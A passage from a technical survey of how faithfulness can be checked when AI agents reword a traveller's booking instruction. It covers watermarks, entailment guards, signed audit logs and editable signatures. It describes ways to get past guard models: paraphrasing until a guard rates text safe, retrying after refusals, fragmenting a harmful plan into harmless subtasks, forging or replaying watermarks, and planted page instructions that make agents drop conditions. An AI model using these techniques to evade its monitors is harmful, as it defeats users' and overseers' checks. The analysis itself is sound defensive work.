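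A secret key marks some combinations of the previous cluster and the current one as "green". While the agent works, it favours tools that produce green combinations. To check a record, the owner counts the green combinations and compares the total with what 300 wrong keys would give. The experiments covered five models with 600 recorded tasks each, and another model rewrote the tools' names and descriptions. These are the shares of records that the owner detected, with about 1% false alarms:

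| Condition | Exact names | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 71–84% |
| Names and descriptions rewritten | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |

Clusters clearly help against rewording, and the gap was even wider in a household simulation, at 92% to 97% compared with at most 1%. But exact names worked better in the other two conditions.

These rates depend on pooling 20 tasks into each record in the table. Individual rewrites were less reliable, and 11.7% moved a tool into a different cluster. A stronger rewriting model raised that to 18.5%. An agent's owner can average out such errors over many steps, but a booking service has only one instruction to check.

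The forgery tests showed the same conflict as the caches. When the clusters were public, an attacker who had seen one marked record could forge others every time. Ji and colleagues replaced the public clusters with groups defined by secret hyperplanes, which cut successful forgeries to 21% with 8 hyperplanes and 1.2% with 64. They used different settings for the detection tests, so it isn't clear that one configuration offers both kinds of protection. With 64 hyperplanes, a description that rewording moved by 15° would stay in the same group only 0.4% of the time. The secret also limits who can check the result. In the dispute over €1800 a night, the traveller and the operator would need a digest that either could verify without trusting a key holder.

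Even with secret groups, an attacker who copied the owner's recorded steps and chained them into new sequences passed 76% to 98% of attempts. Ji and colleagues report that this attack remains unsolved. The equivalent attack on an instruction would be to replay it, which an expiry date or single-use number can prevent.

Another limitation is that the watermark identifies the agent behind a series of tool choices, while the traveller cares whether the meaning of the task has changed. Ji and colleagues exclude such changes from what the watermark should detect. Texts A, B and C would all lead the agent to the same hotel-booking tool, and therefore to the same cluster, whatever the price, refund terms or card.

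## Can a model judge whether a rewrite still means the same?

A model can catch many bad rewrites, but no published check seems reliable enough to approve a payment by itself, especially if an agent is trying to get past it. The check needs both texts, so the booking service keeps the traveller's sentence, perhaps from a delegation token, and gives it to a classifier with the text the service is about to act on. The classifier's designer first has to decide what relation between the two texts it should detect.

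### Equivalence, entailment and parts of a task

The strictest requirement is equivalence. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) calls two instructions equivalent if a competent assistant would take exactly the same actions, on the same objects, under the same conditions, in the same order and with the same authority. Text A meets this definition, but a subtask never does. For example, a prompt that only asks for a list of hotels doesn't ask for a booking. This test would therefore reject every division of the work.

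Entailment is looser and has a direction. We can say that instruction X entails instruction Y if every way of carrying out X also carries out Y.

| Text | Does the instruction entail it? | Does it entail the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | Yes | Yes |
| Text B | Yes | No |
| Text C | Yes | No |
| "List refundable hotels in Lyon" | No | No |

Texts B and C both follow from the instruction, so checking whether a rewrite does so would not detect what is wrong with them. Anyone who books a refundable room at €170 and pays with a personal card has also booked "a hotel room in Lyon" and stayed under €1800. Checking the reverse, whether the instruction follows from the rewrite, would reject both texts, but it would also reject every subtask.

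What ought to hold is that the subtasks together entail the instruction. If I is the instruction, t₁ to tₙ are the subtasks and ⊨ means "entails":

`t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ ⊨ I`

Suppose a model splits the instruction into three prompts for agents: list refundable rooms in Lyon for 12–14 May at €180 or less, reserve a room from that list, and pay with the traveller's own card. The prompts satisfy the instruction only together. A checker needs the whole plan to test this, but a booking service usually has only its own part.

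Developers therefore tend to ask the weaker question of whether a step is a legitimate part of the task. *The Task Shield* (2024) has a model decide whether a tool call contributes directly to the user's task, supports it as a reasonable intermediate step, or contributes nothing. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), this method flags a directive that appears during the task only if its total contribution is exactly zero. Paying with the company card contributes to booking a room, so such a test could easily let it through.

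*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) adds two conditions. The action must serve the user's instruction and not someone else's, and it must not have unauthorised or undesired consequences. The second condition covers the company card, but the judge must predict the consequences before the action runs. AlignmentCheck, a component of *LlamaFirewall* (2025), uses a judge model to check whether the agent's latest action is consistent with the user's goal, given that goal and the agent's earlier steps.

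### SentinelAgent's three layers

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) applies an entailment model to every handover between agents. The preprint concerns US federal agencies, where one agent might take in a benefits claim and another fetch the records. A central service must approve each handover before issuing the next agent a delegation token. It compares every subtask with the user's original goal rather than with the previous agent's version.

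The intent check has three layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects subtasks that contain terms such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".
2. An entailment model compares the goal with the subtask, and only a verdict of "contradiction" counts against the subtask. Patil words the goal as a statement that the agent does only supporting work, and the subtask as a statement of what it is doing now. This wording cut false alarms from 18.0% to 2.0%.
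3. If the model reports a contradiction but the subtask contains an ordinary work term such as "verify" or "calculate", and no forbidden keyword, the service changes the verdict to neutral.

The third layer exists because entailment models tend to treat a change of topic as a contradiction, and most subtasks change the topic somewhat.

Text B would probably pass, because it contains no forbidden keyword and leaving out a restriction does not contradict it. An explicit order to use the company card might lead to a verdict of contradiction, but the third layer would discard that verdict if the same subtask also asked the agent to verify the room's availability.

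Patil bounds the chance that a malicious subtask passes by this product:

`(1 − precision of the entailment model) × (1 − precision of the keyword filter)`

This appears to be a mistake. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, whereas the chance of missing an attack depends on recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm. A model that caught one of sixty attacks and raised no false alarms would have perfect precision, so the formula would put its chance of a miss at zero even though it missed 59. The formula also assumes that the two filters fail independently, and it leaves out the third layer.

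### Where the detection rates come from

Patil reports four detection rates that are easy to confuse, because they come from three different sets of examples.

| Detection rate | Check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Entailment model, off the shelf | Government delegation texts |
| 88.3% | Entailment model, fine-tuned | 190 government delegation texts |
| 13% | Intent check alone | 23 deliberately paraphrased attacks |
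| 13.3% | Intent check with the off-the-shelf model | 150 attacks in the main benchmark |

The 88.3% comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the examples into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each group has served as the test. The model therefore had not trained on the examples it was tested on, but they all came from the same small collection and may share a style. The result also varied by about 8.5 percentage points either way. Fine-tuning raised the entailment model's false alarm rate to 12.3%, and Patil relies on the third layer to remove these false alarms.

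In the paraphrase test, the check caught 3 of 23 attacks (13%). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%, which is poor even at the upper end. It isn't clear how much fine-tuning would help against an attacker who words requests to sound harmless. The similar 13.3% figure is the share of benchmark attacks that had telltale keywords (20 of 150).

Patil's benchmark results also list 88.3% for the fine-tuned model. No whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage (132 would be 88.0% and 133 would be 88.7%), so Patil probably carried the figure over from the cross-validation. If so, nobody knows how well the fine-tuned check does on the benchmark.

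Even a true rate of 88.3% would offer limited protection if the orchestrator can try again after a refusal. If each new wording had an independent 11.7% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass about 71% of the time. A service using such a check should limit retries and treat repeated refusals as a warning.

### What the intent check adds

Of the benchmark's 516 scenarios, 150 are attacks and 366 are harmless. Patil ran the intent check alongside two deterministic ones. The call check tests each call to an outside program against a list of permitted operations and addresses. The output check lets an agent return only listed types of output, such as a summary or a count.

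| Checks in use | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Intent check, off the shelf | 13.3% |
| Call check | 86.7% |
| Output check | 13.3% |
| Call and output checks | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

None of these configurations blocked a harmless scenario. The intent check stopped no attack that the other two components would have missed. Patil says its purpose is to stop an attack before the agent receives a token, which it did in 20 cases. This is a real but small benefit for the only component that tries to deal with meaning.

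The 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Patil built both the system and the benchmark, and designed each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges this and says that a benchmark by outsiders would be stronger evidence. In a further test, the system blocked all 45 attacks, but these used technical tricks such as altered addresses and unlisted names for outputs, so the result is little evidence of how well the system handles paraphrase.

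The benchmark has no category for an agent that makes a permitted call and returns a permitted type of output, but uses the wrong details. The Lyon booking could fail this way. Under text B, the hotel agent would make an ordinary call to the booking service, charge the company card and return an ordinary confirmation. Patil concedes that an attack that passes all three checks would succeed. To prevent the Lyon failure, the call check would also need limits on the price and the card, taken from the traveller's instruction, not from text B.

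### Rice's theorem and the eight ambiguous sentences

Patil argues that no deterministic algorithm can sort ordinary-language delegations into faithful and unfaithful without some misses or false alarms. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Patil calls this an analogy and does not claim to have formally proved that the theorem covers instructions.

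The analogy with Rice's theorem is fairly loose, because the theorem depends on there being infinitely many programs, whereas there are only finitely many instructions of, say, up to a thousand characters. If each has a right answer, a table of those answers exists in principle, even though nobody could write it. Undecidability would also not be a reason to prefer a probabilistic checker, since random choices do not make an undecidable question decidable. Apart from small numerical effects, an entailment model with fixed weights is in any case a deterministic algorithm that makes mistakes.

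Cautious checks are also possible despite undecidability. Some compilers reject a few valid programs to guarantee a property of every program they accept. A booking service could similarly refuse any subtask it cannot show to be within the instruction, even if that means refusing some that are.

Patil has better evidence from eight sentences that each fit both a benign and a harmful task. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or the sale of data to insurers. The off-the-shelf entailment model labeled all eight "neutral", the fine-tuned model labeled six "neutral", and the keyword filter matched none.

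When a sentence could describe either a harmless task or a harmful one, a checker that sees only the sentence must treat both the same way. If it blocks the sentence with probability q, it blocks the harmless task with probability q and lets the harmful one through with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A larger model or a careful person would face the same limit.

This problem comes from missing information, and further facts can solve it. If a sub-agent is told to "pay with the card on file", comparing that instruction with the traveller's sentence can't show whether it is faithful. That depends on whose card is on file, which the service can look up.

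### Rewording and translating the request

A service could use a larger language model as its judge, though some such judges change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to meaning. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards, models that decide whether an agent's next action is safe, on 1,220 recorded steps that came from 58 user instructions. They reworded or translated the instruction but left the rest of the record unchanged, including the action under review, so a sound guard should have kept its verdict. As a control, they changed only white space, and one open model, gpt-oss-120b, still changed 12.7% of its verdicts.

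Rewording in English raised the rate of changed verdicts only slightly above that background noise, by at most 1.4 percentage points for any general-purpose guard and by 3.5 for ShieldAgent, which was trained specifically to judge agents. Translation had a larger effect. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average rise was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. Mid-sized open models mostly blocked more harmless steps, while some of the smaller ones missed more attacks.

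Failures on some instructions were much more severe than these averages suggest. When an instruction asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard, another purpose-built guard, blocked 12% of the steps in English and 92% in Turkish. A traveller who wrote the Lyon instruction in Turkish might find the assistant could hardly do anything.

The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was almost perfectly stable under paraphrase. But it also gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request. It could evidently recognise the attacks from the rest of the record, where the agent's own reasoning often restated the request. This worked well on the benchmark, but a guard that doesn't use the instruction can't tell whether text B is faithful to it. Stability under paraphrase is therefore not enough to show that a guard compares meanings.

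Demirkiran and Ernstberger also had two models judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, to make sure that the rewrites were fair. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 521 of 522, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 516. These rates are weak evidence of how often the judges would miss an unfaithful rewrite, because nearly all of the rewrites were equivalent. The rewrites, most of them by another model, were written to preserve the meaning, and automatic checks had already rejected any that changed details such as amounts. A human reader repaired one and rejected none, so a judge that accepted everything would have done about as well.

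The Amharic translations were a harder test. One judge accepted 51 of the 58 and the other accepted 55, and their objections led to four repairs. One of the repaired translations had turned "both lunch and dinner" into "lunch or dinner", a small change that could spoil a booking. Nobody on the team reads Amharic, so the translations may still contain errors that both judges missed.

### Rewording the text under judgement

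Those tests kept the action fixed and changed the request, whereas in a booking service the traveller's sentence stays fixed and the orchestrator chooses the wording that the guard has to judge. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested something closer to this by paraphrasing chatbot responses and having six open guard models rate their safety. One refusal scored 0.98 out of 1, while another with essentially the same meaning scored 0.41.

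Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses it had rated clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the clearly safe responses had a paraphrase rated unsafe. There were probably few unsafe responses to begin with, since the rates include exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. A small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning. Even so, the asymmetry is worrying, because an orchestrator needs only one wording that the guard rates safe to get approval.

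Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the average rate of changed labels by 45% to 81%. Training each guard towards the average score for a set of paraphrases made it more consistent, but partly by pushing its scores towards "safe", and its accuracy fell. A more cautious target improved accuracy for most of the guards.

### Semantic Intent Fragmentation

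A guard could judge every subtask correctly and still approve a bad plan. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a user makes one routine-sounding request and the orchestrator divides it into subtasks that look harmless separately but together break company policy. In one scenario, the user asks for live customer account figures that the board can open on personal devices. One agent extracts the records, another converts them for a dashboard, and a third publishes them to an outside service without the required approval.

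The subtasks here may be fully faithful to the request, since the user asked for the outcome. A judge that, like AlignmentCheck, compared each subtask with the stated goal found them all aligned in all 14 scenarios. This comparison could not reveal the breach because the policy was not in the instruction.

A condition in the instruction, such as that the room be refundable, can be lost in a similar way. Suppose one Lyon prompt is to list all rooms at €180 or less, and the next is to reserve the cheapest room on the list. Listing non-refundable rooms does no harm, and reserving the cheapest would be fine if the list contained only refundable ones. Together, the two prompts could easily lead to a non-refundable booking.

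Ahad and colleagues counted 10 of the 14 plans as successful attacks. All 42 subtasks passed the two classifiers that served as the gate, but these were content-moderation models, which are not designed to detect breaches of a data policy. When the researchers used a language model to check whether any single step exceeded the authorised scope, it flagged all 14 plans. The gate therefore missed the breaches partly because it used the wrong kind of model.

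They propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts. They report that two plan-level checks together caught all ten attacks, with no false alarms on eight harmless plans. One check was a judge model that read the complete plan. It was bound to catch all ten, because the researchers had counted an attack as successful only if that same model called the plan unsafe. The other check, which used fixed rules about where data came from and where they would go, is more informative. It flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the harmless plans. This was a small pilot with a simulated pipeline, but the idea is easy to adopt and similar to the joint entailment test above.

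Individual actions need checking even when the plan has been checked. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats the two as separate judgements, because an agent can stay on task overall and still do something improper along the way. Its example is a cooking assistant that suggests recipes while secretly recording the conversation in the room. Some combinations of actions can be ruled out without a judge. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a delegated permission can include a list of pairs of actions that an agent may not combine, and agents further down the chain can add to the list but not shorten it.

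### What a signature on the verdict proves

A service might ask the guard to sign its verdict, so that nobody can later alter it or deny issuing it. The signature protects right and wrong verdicts equally well. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which describes a system for signed audits, reports a formal check that a "False" verdict is as hard to alter or disown as a "True" one.

It is more useful to know which guard produced the verdict. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run the guard in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer whose hardware or firmware can sign a statement about the code running there. The statement contains a hash of the guard program and this commitment to the input x and the response r:

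`d = Hash(x, r)`

Anyone with the published code, the input and the response can check the statement. Verification correctly failed in every test where the researchers altered the guard, the statement or the response. The protection made the guard and the agent 25% to 38% slower and required a much more expensive server.

The proof doesn't show how accurate the guard is. In these experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Each of those mistakes could still have come with a valid proof. Because the guard's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise evading it. The guard model ran at an outside service, so the hardware attested to the code that sent the question, but users had to trust the service for the answer. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

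SentinelAgent's tokens would be weaker evidence in a dispute because Patil signs them with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. Anyone able to check a token could therefore have forged it, so in the argument over €1800 a night, the traveller would have no reason to accept a token from an operator that held the key.

For the Lyon booking, the signed record should include the digests of both texts, the guard's version and the exact question. A guard could correctly answer yes to "Does text B contribute to the booking?" and also to "Does text B permit something the traveller ruled out?" If the record contained only a signed "yes", an auditor could not tell which question the guard had answered.

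## Can each rewrite be recorded, or limited to permitted edits?

A signed log can record every rewrite, and an auditor can use it to find which agent dropped a condition, if someone has kept the texts. Limiting rewrites is harder because signature schemes that tolerate edits only work for edits a program can recognise, such as deleting a marked passage. Neither approach shows whether a rewrite is faithful to the original instruction.

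### The SPICE intent chain

*Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes one design for such a log. It is an individual Internet-Draft from March 2026, aimed at SPICE, an IETF working group on digital credentials. It expired on 19 September, and no newer version seems to have appeared by early December. Work on it may resume, since it is still cited in a companion draft from June about which agents took part in a task, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

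The draft is meant to settle disputes. In its main example, an agent produces a harmful instruction, a filter fails to catch it and a second agent acts on it. The first agent's operator then claims that the filter must have inserted the instruction. To make such claims checkable, each agent or filter adds an entry to a shared log with its identity, the time, and digests of its input and output. It signs the entry with its own key, whereas in HDP the issuer signs every hop record. Each entry's output digest must equal the next entry's input digest.

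Suppose the orchestrator turns the traveller's sentence into text A, and a travel agent shortens text A to text B. A booking agent turns text B into a tool call that names no card. Finally, a simple program fills in missing fields before the call goes to the hotel, and its rule for a missing card is to use the company's. The log would then have four entries:

| Entry | Signed by | Received | Produced |
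|---|---|---|---|
| e₀ | Orchestrator | d₀ (the traveller's sentence) | d_A (text A) |
| e₁ | Travel agent | d_A (text A) | d_B (text B) |
| e₂ | Booking agent | d_B (text B) | d_T (call without a card) |
| e₃ | Form filter | d_T (call without a card) | d_U (call with the company card) |

The real log contains only the digests, not the descriptions in brackets. If J(x) is again the canonical form of a record and kᵢ the key of whoever adds entry i, each entry has a digest and a signature:

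`Lᵢ = H(J(eᵢ))`

`sᵢ = Sign(kᵢ, Lᵢ)`

A Merkle tree then combines these digests into one. The software hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the Merkle root, remains:

`N₀₁ = H(L₀ || L₁)`

`N₂₃ = H(L₂ || L₃)`

`root = H(N₀₁ || N₂₃)`

Changing any entry changes the root. An authorisation server puts the root in a signed token that is sent with the request, while the entries stay in a registry, a database that only allows additions. The root stays the same size however long the log gets, which helps because Krishnan and colleagues expect 20 to 50 entries or more. The tree also lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. To confirm that the travel agent's entry belongs to the log, the auditor recomputes the root from that entry, L₀ and N₂₃. In a log of 50 entries, six digests besides the entry itself are enough.

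The draft has some problems that a second version would need to fix. In the main text, an entry's digest leaves out the entry's own digest and signature fields, but the sample code hashes the whole entry, so two programmers could get different roots from the same log. The server also computes a new root each time it issues a token, so an early token covers only the start of the log, but the token doesn't record how many entries its root covers. The audit procedure compares the token's root with that of a tree built from all the entries, so an auditor who followed it literally could find a mismatch in a log that nobody had tampered with. The auditor would then have to try shorter portions from the start of the log until one matched. No root protects entries that an agent adds after the last token. In the Lyon log, one such entry might be e₃, which records the choice of card.

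### Who dropped the card ban?

Suppose the traveller finds the hotel bill on the company card and complains. An auditor retrieves the token and the log, recomputes the root, and checks the signatures and the links between entries. The auditor then compares the texts and finds the card ban in text A but not in text B. The travel agent signed the entry with text A as input and text B as output, so its operator can't blame the orchestrator unless somebody stole the agent's key.

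The log doesn't show whether dropping the ban was acceptable. The travel agent's operator might argue that the agent's job was to find a room and payment was someone else's concern. The booking agent never saw the ban, and the form filter followed its published rule. To judge whether any agent was at fault, the auditor needs to know what each was supposed to pass on, which might be in a contract or the orchestrator's plan but isn't in the log. Another individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), argues that an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which existing tools often record as isolated events.

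The first entry is weaker evidence than the others because the traveller does not sign it. Like an HDP token issued by the assistant's operator, it proves only what the orchestrator recorded, so an auditor should compare the first input with a commitment that the traveller signed.

When two entries don't match, the log may also fail to show which agent is at fault. Suppose the orchestrator's entry gives text A as its output and the travel agent's entry gives text B as its input. The orchestrator may have logged text A and sent text B, or the travel agent may have received text A and logged text B. Krishnan and colleagues write that the faulty entry identifies the responsible agent, but both entries have valid signatures, so the log doesn't show which one is faulty. The travel agent could protect itself by checking the orchestrator's entry before starting work and refusing any text that doesn't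 match it.

The matching rule also leaves out anything else an agent read. Each entry has only one input digest, which must equal the previous entry's output digest, so the log can't record the web pages that the travel agent visited between receiving text A and writing text B. If a hotel's page contained planted instructions for booking agents to leave out payment conditions, the log would correctly show that the travel agent dropped the ban, but it would contain no trace of the attack. Adding a list of digests for the other inputs would fix this, though the list would be very long for an agent that reads hundreds of pages.

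### Reproducible and faithful steps

Krishnan and colleagues divide the entries into two types, according to the step each one records. A "deterministic" step follows fixed rules, as the form filter does, and its entry includes a digest of those rules. An auditor who has the input and the rules can repeat the step and check whether the output matches. A "non-deterministic" step involves a model, whose output the auditor can't expect to reproduce, so the signature is the only evidence of what the step produced.

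The distinction helps in choosing how to check a step, but it is a poor guide to which steps are dangerous. In the draft's own example, a rule-based filter lowers a support ticket's priority from "critical" to "medium" because the original value exceeded a limit. Anyone can reproduce that change, but it could still be wrong for the person who wrote the ticket. The Lyon form filter likewise picks the company card every time. Text A is faithful, even though it came from a model that might never produce the same words again.

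### Checks after the event

The draft recommends only light checks when the request reaches the hotel. The hotel verifies the token's signature, confirms that the token contains a root and may look up the types of entry in the log. A policy could require a guard model's entry after every model output. Such an entry shows that a guard ran, but not that it compared the right texts.

Krishnan and colleagues leave the rest until later because the agents have already produced the content, checking every signature takes time, and the hotel doesn't have the texts to compare with the digests. They recommend full verification before high-risk actions such as transfers and deletions, which would probably include a payment. Full verification wouldn't have stopped the Lyon booking, because every signature and link in that log is valid, and somebody would have had to read the texts to find the problem.

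The registry stores only digests, which protects privacy and saves space. Nobody can reconstruct text A from d_A, so it matters who keeps the texts. The draft recommends keeping the log for as long as auditors may need it and archiving the tokens separately, because the registry doesn't hold them. It leaves access to the texts up to each deployment. At least one party usually has an interest in keeping each text. The orchestrator's operator would want text A to show that it passed on the ban, and the booking agent's operator would want text B to show that it never received the ban. This works less well if one company runs all the agents, since it could lose both texts.

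Krishnan and colleagues recommend adding a random value to short, structured content before hashing it, to prevent someone from guessing the content from its digest. But the sender's output digest has to equal the receiver's input digest, so both must use the same random value, which the sender would have to pass along with the text.

### When the orchestrator splits the task

The Lyon log worked because each agent passed a single text to the next. Now suppose the orchestrator writes one prompt for a search agent and another for a payment agent. The payment agent later combines its own prompt with the offers that the search agent found:

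| Step | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The traveller's sentence | Search prompt |
| Orchestrator | The traveller's sentence | Payment prompt |
| Search agent | Search prompt | List of offers |
| Payment agent | Payment prompt and list of offers | Payment call |

The first step produces the search prompt, but the second step starts from the traveller's sentence again. Under the draft's matching rule, this counts as a broken link, so an auditor would wrongly report corruption. The last step has two inputs but a field for only one. Agents that work in parallel also add their entries in whatever order they finish, so even an accurate log would fail the check in several places.

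A linear chain therefore doesn't fit the most common reason for having an orchestrator. The log needs a different way to link entries, such as having each entry name all the earlier entries it used. An auditor could then follow the payment branch separately and check whether the card ban reached the agent that needed it. The Merkle tree wouldn't have to change, since it can commit to any list of entries.

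The companion draft on agents' identities is more flexible here. Prasad and colleagues let an authorisation server issue several successor tokens from one earlier state, and each token's commitment points to its parent. They preferred this design to a Merkle tree because it needs no rules for ordering the branches. But they leave open how branches merge again, and a token proves only one path through the task, not that no other branch exists. An auditor could therefore check a payment agent's valid token without learning that there is a second payment agent.

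Prasad and colleagues also mention "semantic-equivalent" commitments as future work. With these, two encodings of the same signed record could give the same digest. Despite the name, they would not cover paraphrases, which is what the traveller needs.

### Signatures that survive an edit

Instead of recording every rewrite, the traveller could sign the instruction in a way that allows some edits and no others. Johnson, Molnar, Song and Wagner (2002), in *Homomorphic Signature Schemes*, described redactable signatures, which let anyone delete parts of a signed text without the signer's key. In a simple version, the traveller's device splits the sentence into three blocks:

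- m₁: "Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May,"
- m₂: "at most €180 a night,"
- m₃: "and do not pay with the company card."

It hashes each block with its own random value and signs the three results together:

`cᵢ = H(rᵢ || mᵢ)`

`s = Sign(k, c₁ || c₂ || c₃)`

To hide the price limit from the hotel, the orchestrator sends c₂ in place of m₂ and r₂. The hotel computes c₁ and c₃ from the remaining text and checks s as usual. It can tell that a block is missing but not what it contained. This would solve a problem with the HDP token, which shows every reader the traveller's price limit.

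The orchestrator could remove m₃ in the same way, and the signature would still be valid. *Content Extraction Signatures* (Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, 2001) lets the signer specify which parts others may remove, so the traveller could allow the price limit to be removed but not the card ban. The size of the blocks also matters. If every word were a separate block, someone could remove only the "not" from "do not pay with the company card", although a visible gap would at least warn a careful reader.

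Sanitizable signatures permit replacement as well as deletion. Ateniese, Chou and colleagues introduced them in *Sanitizable Signatures* (2005). The signer names a party, the sanitizer, and marks the blocks that it may change. For those blocks, the signer uses a chameleon hash CH, for which the sanitizer holds a secret key. With the key, the sanitizer can take any new text m′ and find a value r′ such that

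`CH(m′, r′) = CH(m, r)`

The hash stays the same, so the original signature remains valid. Without the key, finding replacement text with the same hash is infeasible. The traveller could make the orchestrator the sanitizer and let it replace "hotel room in Lyon" with "hotel room near the main station in Lyon". But the orchestrator could also write "apartment in Paris", because the basic scheme controls which block changes but not what the new block means. *Extended Sanitizable Signatures* (2006), by Klonowski and Lauks, adds an option to restrict a block to a list of approved values.

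Ateniese and colleagues also wanted a sanitized message to look like an original, so that readers can't tell whether anyone has edited it. This makes sense for a medical record with the patient's name replaced, but a hotel that wants to know which words are the traveller's own would prefer to see what was edited.

### Why no scheme covers "any faithful rewrite"

Text A has different words in a different order, so it is neither a deletion nor a replacement within one marked block. For the signature to cover text A, the traveller would have to make the whole sentence editable, and the signature would then cover text C as well.

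The traveller could instead approve many wordings in advance. If the sentence had ten phrases with four acceptable versions each, there would be 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. A Merkle tree could commit to all of them, and the orchestrator would need only 20 digests to prove that its text was on the list. But somebody would first have to check that every combination was faithful, and an orchestrator free to write its own text would probably produce a wording that wasn't on the list. It could be required to pick from the list, but then it might as well send the original.

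More general schemes exist. Ahn, Boneh and colleagues (2012), in *Computing on Authenticated Data*, define signatures for which anyone can turn a signature on m into one on m′, provided that the two satisfy a chosen relation:

`P(m, m′) = 1`

In principle, P could be "m′ is a faithful rewrite of m", but the designer has to supply P in a form that a computer can evaluate, and nobody has such a test for faithfulness. The designer could use an entailment model as P, but any harmful rewrite that the model accepted would then get a valid signature. If the scheme also let agents edit text that had already been edited, a series of small changes could again turn "refundable" into "flexible price".

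The relation can be exact for narrower edits. A program can check that "€180" became "180 EUR", that "12–14 May" became two dates under an agreed convention, or that a form uses the approved translation of a field name. In the intent chain's terms, these steps are deterministic. If the booking service has the traveller's sentence and the rule, it can repeat the conversion before it books, without any special signature.

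### Email has the same problem

Email systems have dealt with edits to signed text for much longer. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's domain signs a hash of the message body and selected header fields. A mailing list often adds its name to the subject line and a footer to the body. Either edit can invalidate the signature, even though most readers would say the message hasn't changed.

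DKIM lets a sender sign only the first part of the body, so a mailing list can append a footer without breaking the signature, but so can an attacker append other text. If the traveller had signed the Lyon sentence this way, an agent could add "If that card fails, use the company card" and the signature would still verify. Permitting only additions at the end can therefore still allow an edit that reverses a condition.

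Under Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental protocol from 2019, each server along the way records whether the message passed its checks on arrival and signs that record. The recipient can then see that the original signature was valid before the mailing list edited the message. But the record doesn't show what the list changed, so the recipient has to trust the list.

DKIM's proposed successor records the change itself. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, require a server that edits a message to add new hashes and a "recipe" for undoing the edit. The draft has more standing than the agent protocols because an IETF working group has adopted it, though it is still unfinished. Version 09 dates from 1 November. If a list adds a footer to a message of ten lines, the recipe for the body tells the recipient to copy lines 1 to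 10:

`{"b": [{"c": [1, 10]}]}`

The recipient follows the recipe to recover the original, then checks it against the first signature. It can then see what each server changed and give more or less weight to that server's reputation.

Recipes suit small edits. According to the IETF's announcement of an earlier draft on the method, it would normally serve to remove added data and not to reverse large, complex changes. A recipe for turning text A back into the instruction would have nothing useful to copy, so it would have to include the whole sentence:

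`{"b": [{"d": ["Book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for 12–14 May, at most €180 a night, and do not pay with the company card."]}]}`

A recipe for undoing a paraphrase therefore amounts to attaching the original, much as a delegation token does. DKIM2 also allows a server to declare that nobody can recreate the earlier message body. The recipient may accept this if it knows and trusts the server, for example because it pays the server's operator to filter its mail. An agent that summarised an instruction and discarded the original could make only the same kind of declaration.

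On the working group's mailing list, Moccia (2026) objected to recipes on privacy grounds. Some servers deliberately delete confidential data or malicious attachments, and a recipe that undoes the deletion has to contain the deleted material. Moccia doubts that operators always have a legal basis for creating such records under European data protection law. The objection would also apply to a log with the full text of every rewrite, which could preserve details that an agent had good reason to withhold from the next agent.

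### Proof of which model wrote the text

A signed log entry shows that the travel agent's operator vouches for text B, but the operator could have typed it by hand or used a cheaper model than it promised. In a third draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of evidence meant to prove how an agent computed its output.

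The first uses attested hardware, as Jin and colleagues did for their guard program, but runs the model itself inside the isolated environment. The signed statement ties a particular model to an input and an output. Anyone who relies on it has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the isolation.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. If F is the published digest of the model's weights W, the proof shows that the operator knows weights for which

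`H(W) = F and model(W, input) = output`

The checker doesn't have to trust a manufacturer or see the weights, but the proofs take a lot of computation. Krishnan and colleagues put the current limit at models of about 100 million parameters, with each output taking minutes to hours to prove, whereas they consider attested hardware fast enough for large models. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also calls such proofs infeasible for models with billions of parameters. *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) goes further and claims that ordinary serverless AI services can't yet use either proofs or attested hardware without changing their infrastructure. Rotzin and Ding's team work for companies and propose alternatives, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulties.

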